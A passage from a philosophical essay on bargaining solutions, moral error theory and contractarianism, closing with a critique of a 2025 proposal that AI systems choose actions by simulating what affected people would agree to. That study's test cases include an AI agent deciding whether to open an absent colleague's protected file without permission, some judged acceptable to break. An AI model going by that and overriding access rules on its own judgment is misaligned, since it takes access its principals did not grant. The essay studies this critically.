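People who believe in moral facts may have the same difficulty. Suppose an arbitrator knows that everyone's interests matter equally. A utilitarian will say that this requires maximising the total gain, and an egalitarian will say that it requires making gains equal. Even theorists who start from the same situation disagree. Rawls argued that people who don't know their place in society would choose to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. Harsanyi argued that they would maximise average utility, and Moehler argues that they would choose a version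 of the Nash solution.

Moral facts might also exist but not settle which rule to use. Perhaps it is a fact that Ann shouldn't get the whole pie, but there is no fact about whether she should get 0.618 or 0.667 of it. A believer in moral facts would then have to choose between the two rules on other grounds, just as an error theorist does.

This is a good reply to anyone who blames the whole problem on error theory, but it doesn't make any rule less arbitrary. An error theorist is also still in a slightly different position from a moral realist. If a moral fact selects the Nash rule, an arbitrator who discovers it can tell Ben that he is mistaken, whether or not Ben cares, which an error theorist can never do. The difference matters less in practice, because if Ben doesn't care about moral facts, he will refuse to sign in either case.

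### A principle for people who disagree about morality

Moehler uses moral ideals only where people share them. Moehler's later book *Contractarianism* (2020) defends a purely instrumental morality for deeply diverse societies, where people's moral views may conflict severely or some people may have none. These people may still share a goal, such as lasting peace, which Moehler thinks is enough to justify some rules to them. An error theorist and a believer in moral facts could both accept this argument, since it doesn't depend on whether moral facts exist.

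Messina and Wiens limit the argument to conflicts that no shared convention, moral principle or arbitrator can resolve, and in which the parties are prepared to use violence. It therefore doesn't cover Ann and Ben's dispute over a pie.

For such conflicts, Moehler proposes the stabilized Nash solution, which secures both parties' basic needs before dividing the rest according to bargaining power. If there isn't enough to meet those needs, he uses the ordinary Nash solution, so the protection disappears in the worst shortages.

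Messina and Wiens objected that the stronger party may prefer fighting to this solution. In a dispute over 100 units between Rowan and Collins, for example, their formula gives Rowan 55, while fighting would get him 60. But the formula seems to count Collins's protection twice. It first takes 20 units out of the stakes to raise her from the 10 she would get by fighting to the 30 she needs. It then divides the remaining 80 as if she could still count on 30 of those without a deal. If we instead raise her baseline to 30 and apply the Nash rule, Collins gets 35 and Rowan gets 65, which is more than he would get by fighting. This simpler calculation also seems closer to Moehler's talk of a "stabilized starting point".

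Moehler's argument therefore survives that objection, but it still has a gap. Rowan would rather have the 75 units that the ordinary Nash rule gives him than 65, so he has reason to accept 65 only if he believes that Collins would fight over an offer of 25. Fighting would leave her with 10. She might be desperate enough to fight anyway, but then the numbers don't describe her preferences accurately.

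In other cases nobody is desperate. If fighting would leave Rowan with 40 and Collins with 10, the ordinary Nash rule already gives Collins 35, which is more than she needs. Raising her baseline to 30 would give her 45, and Rowan has no reason to hand over the extra 10. Moehler holds that rational people have a fundamental interest in starting negotiations with their basic needs met. Messina and Wiens reply that the standard theory of rationality includes no such requirement, and that Moehler would need a further premise, perhaps about fairness or human nature. An error theorist could use a premise about human nature if it were true of people in Rowan's position.

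### People with nothing to offer

None of the axioms determines who counts as a party. Suppose Eve asks for some of Ann and Ben's pie. If they let her in, the Nash rule gives her two fifths of it. Symmetry would protect Eve once she was a party. But if she can't stop Ann and Ben from dividing the pie without her, neither has a selfish reason to include her.

The mill and the tannery might exclude people in a more harmful way. If taller chimneys would send all their smoke over a village whose residents can neither pay nor sue, both factories may prefer chimneys to clean disposal. The agreement would be Pareto-optimal for the two factories because the harm to the villagers isn't counted.

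Gauthier illustrated this problem in 1979 with an imagined planet that has two islands. The Purple People live in a just and prosperous society, while the Green People are about to run out of resources. The Purples discover the Greens, who can't cross the sea or fight back. Some Purples want to give up their comfortable lives to rescue the Greens, some want to trade with them from their current positions, and some want to leave them alone. The Hobbists among the Purples point out that if there is no agreement, the Purples do best by killing the Greens and taking their island. Since this is the true baseline, the Greens have nothing to offer that the Purples can't take.

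Gauthier thinks it would be wrong to kill the Greens even if the Purples felt nothing for them. But he admits that he can't derive this from mutual advantage alone, and needs something like the proviso against bettering oneself by worsening others to defend it. He concludes optimistically that he has given distributive justice a rational basis, but he is pessimistic about doing the same for the rest of morality. An error theorist has to be even more pessimistic, because they can't say, as Gauthier can, that the Hobbists are wrong.

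The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews several attempts by defenders of agreement-based morality to include more people. Lawrence Becker points out that many disabled people can contribute to society, or could with suitable help, so others gain by providing it. For those who can't, he proposes a social insurance scheme that everyone has reason to join because anyone might come to need it. But people who know they are healthy would want to pay less for it than people who are already disabled. Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers argue that people who depend on others can contribute by building trust, which makes all agreements easier to enforce. This includes more people, but not those whose care burdens others more than the trust benefits them.

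Andrew Cohen has a different suggestion for animals. Bob could refuse to make any agreement with Jane unless she also accepts duties to his dog, Rosko. This requires no moral facts, and it could protect Eve, the villagers or the Greens equally well if someone with bargaining power insisted on including them. But their protection would depend on who happened to care about them and how much. The critic of fictionalism adds that empathy is strongest towards people who are familiar or physically present, so it tends to be weakest towards strangers and future generations, who also have the least to offer in return.

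So an error theorist can say, on non-moral grounds, that the people who count are those whose consent the others need. Every party has a reason to accept this answer, but the people it excludes have no reason to.

### Agreements simulated by AI

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) also relies on hypothetical agreement, proposing that when an AI system's decision affects people with conflicting goals, the system should aim for what those people would agree to under ideal conditions. Working this out takes a lot of time and resources, so the system should often use a less demanding method, such as simulating a negotiation, considering what would happen if everyone acted in the same way, or following a rule that people have already settled on. It should spend more effort when the stakes are high or the case is unusual.

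The researchers tested this with 240 cases in which an AI agent must decide, for example, whether to open an absent colleague's protected file without permission. In half the cases, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone affected. Models told to follow rules used little computation but often got these cases wrong. Models told to simulate a bargain got nearly every case right but used the most computation, and those told to choose between the two methods fell in between on both accuracy and computation. The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, using the agreement ideal as their standard, so the results show that models can apply the ideal when asked, but not that it is the right ideal.

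The test doesn't show which agreement to choose either. The models only had to decide whether an action was acceptable, so it couldn't distinguish the Nash rule from the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which equalises the parties' fractions of their maximal gains. When Levine and colleagues formalise their proposal, they use the Nash product, measured from a non-cooperative baseline, and call this "one compelling approach". They also mention the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and note that much of their account would work with a different objective, but they don't argue for preferring one bargaining solution to another.

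The formula also brings back a problem that the Nash rule was supposed to avoid: the outcome depends on the units used to measure utility. The system chooses the method with the highest expected Nash product after subtracting the method's cost. Suppose it can either split Ann and Ben's pie evenly, which gives a product of 0.354, or run a simulation that finds the Nash division, which gives 0.385. If the simulation costs 0.04, the system should split the pie evenly. But if we write Ben's utility as 2√(1 − x) instead of √(1 − x), both products double, the difference between them grows from 0.031 to 0.063, and the system should run the simulation. Ann's share then rises from a half to two thirds, although only the units of Ben's utility have changed.

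The proposal includes more people, since everyone whom a decision might affect would ideally take part in the negotiation, including the villagers under the smoke. Levine and colleagues want a fair process that stops one party from imposing its view on others, and they exclude agreements that rest on deception, manipulation or coercion. A company that builds such a system may have selfish reasons to adopt these conditions, such as winning the public's trust. Without such reasons, it would adopt them only if it cared about the people its system affects or accepted a moral premise. Taking part also may not help the villagers much if bargaining starts from a non-cooperative baseline in which their village is full of smoke.
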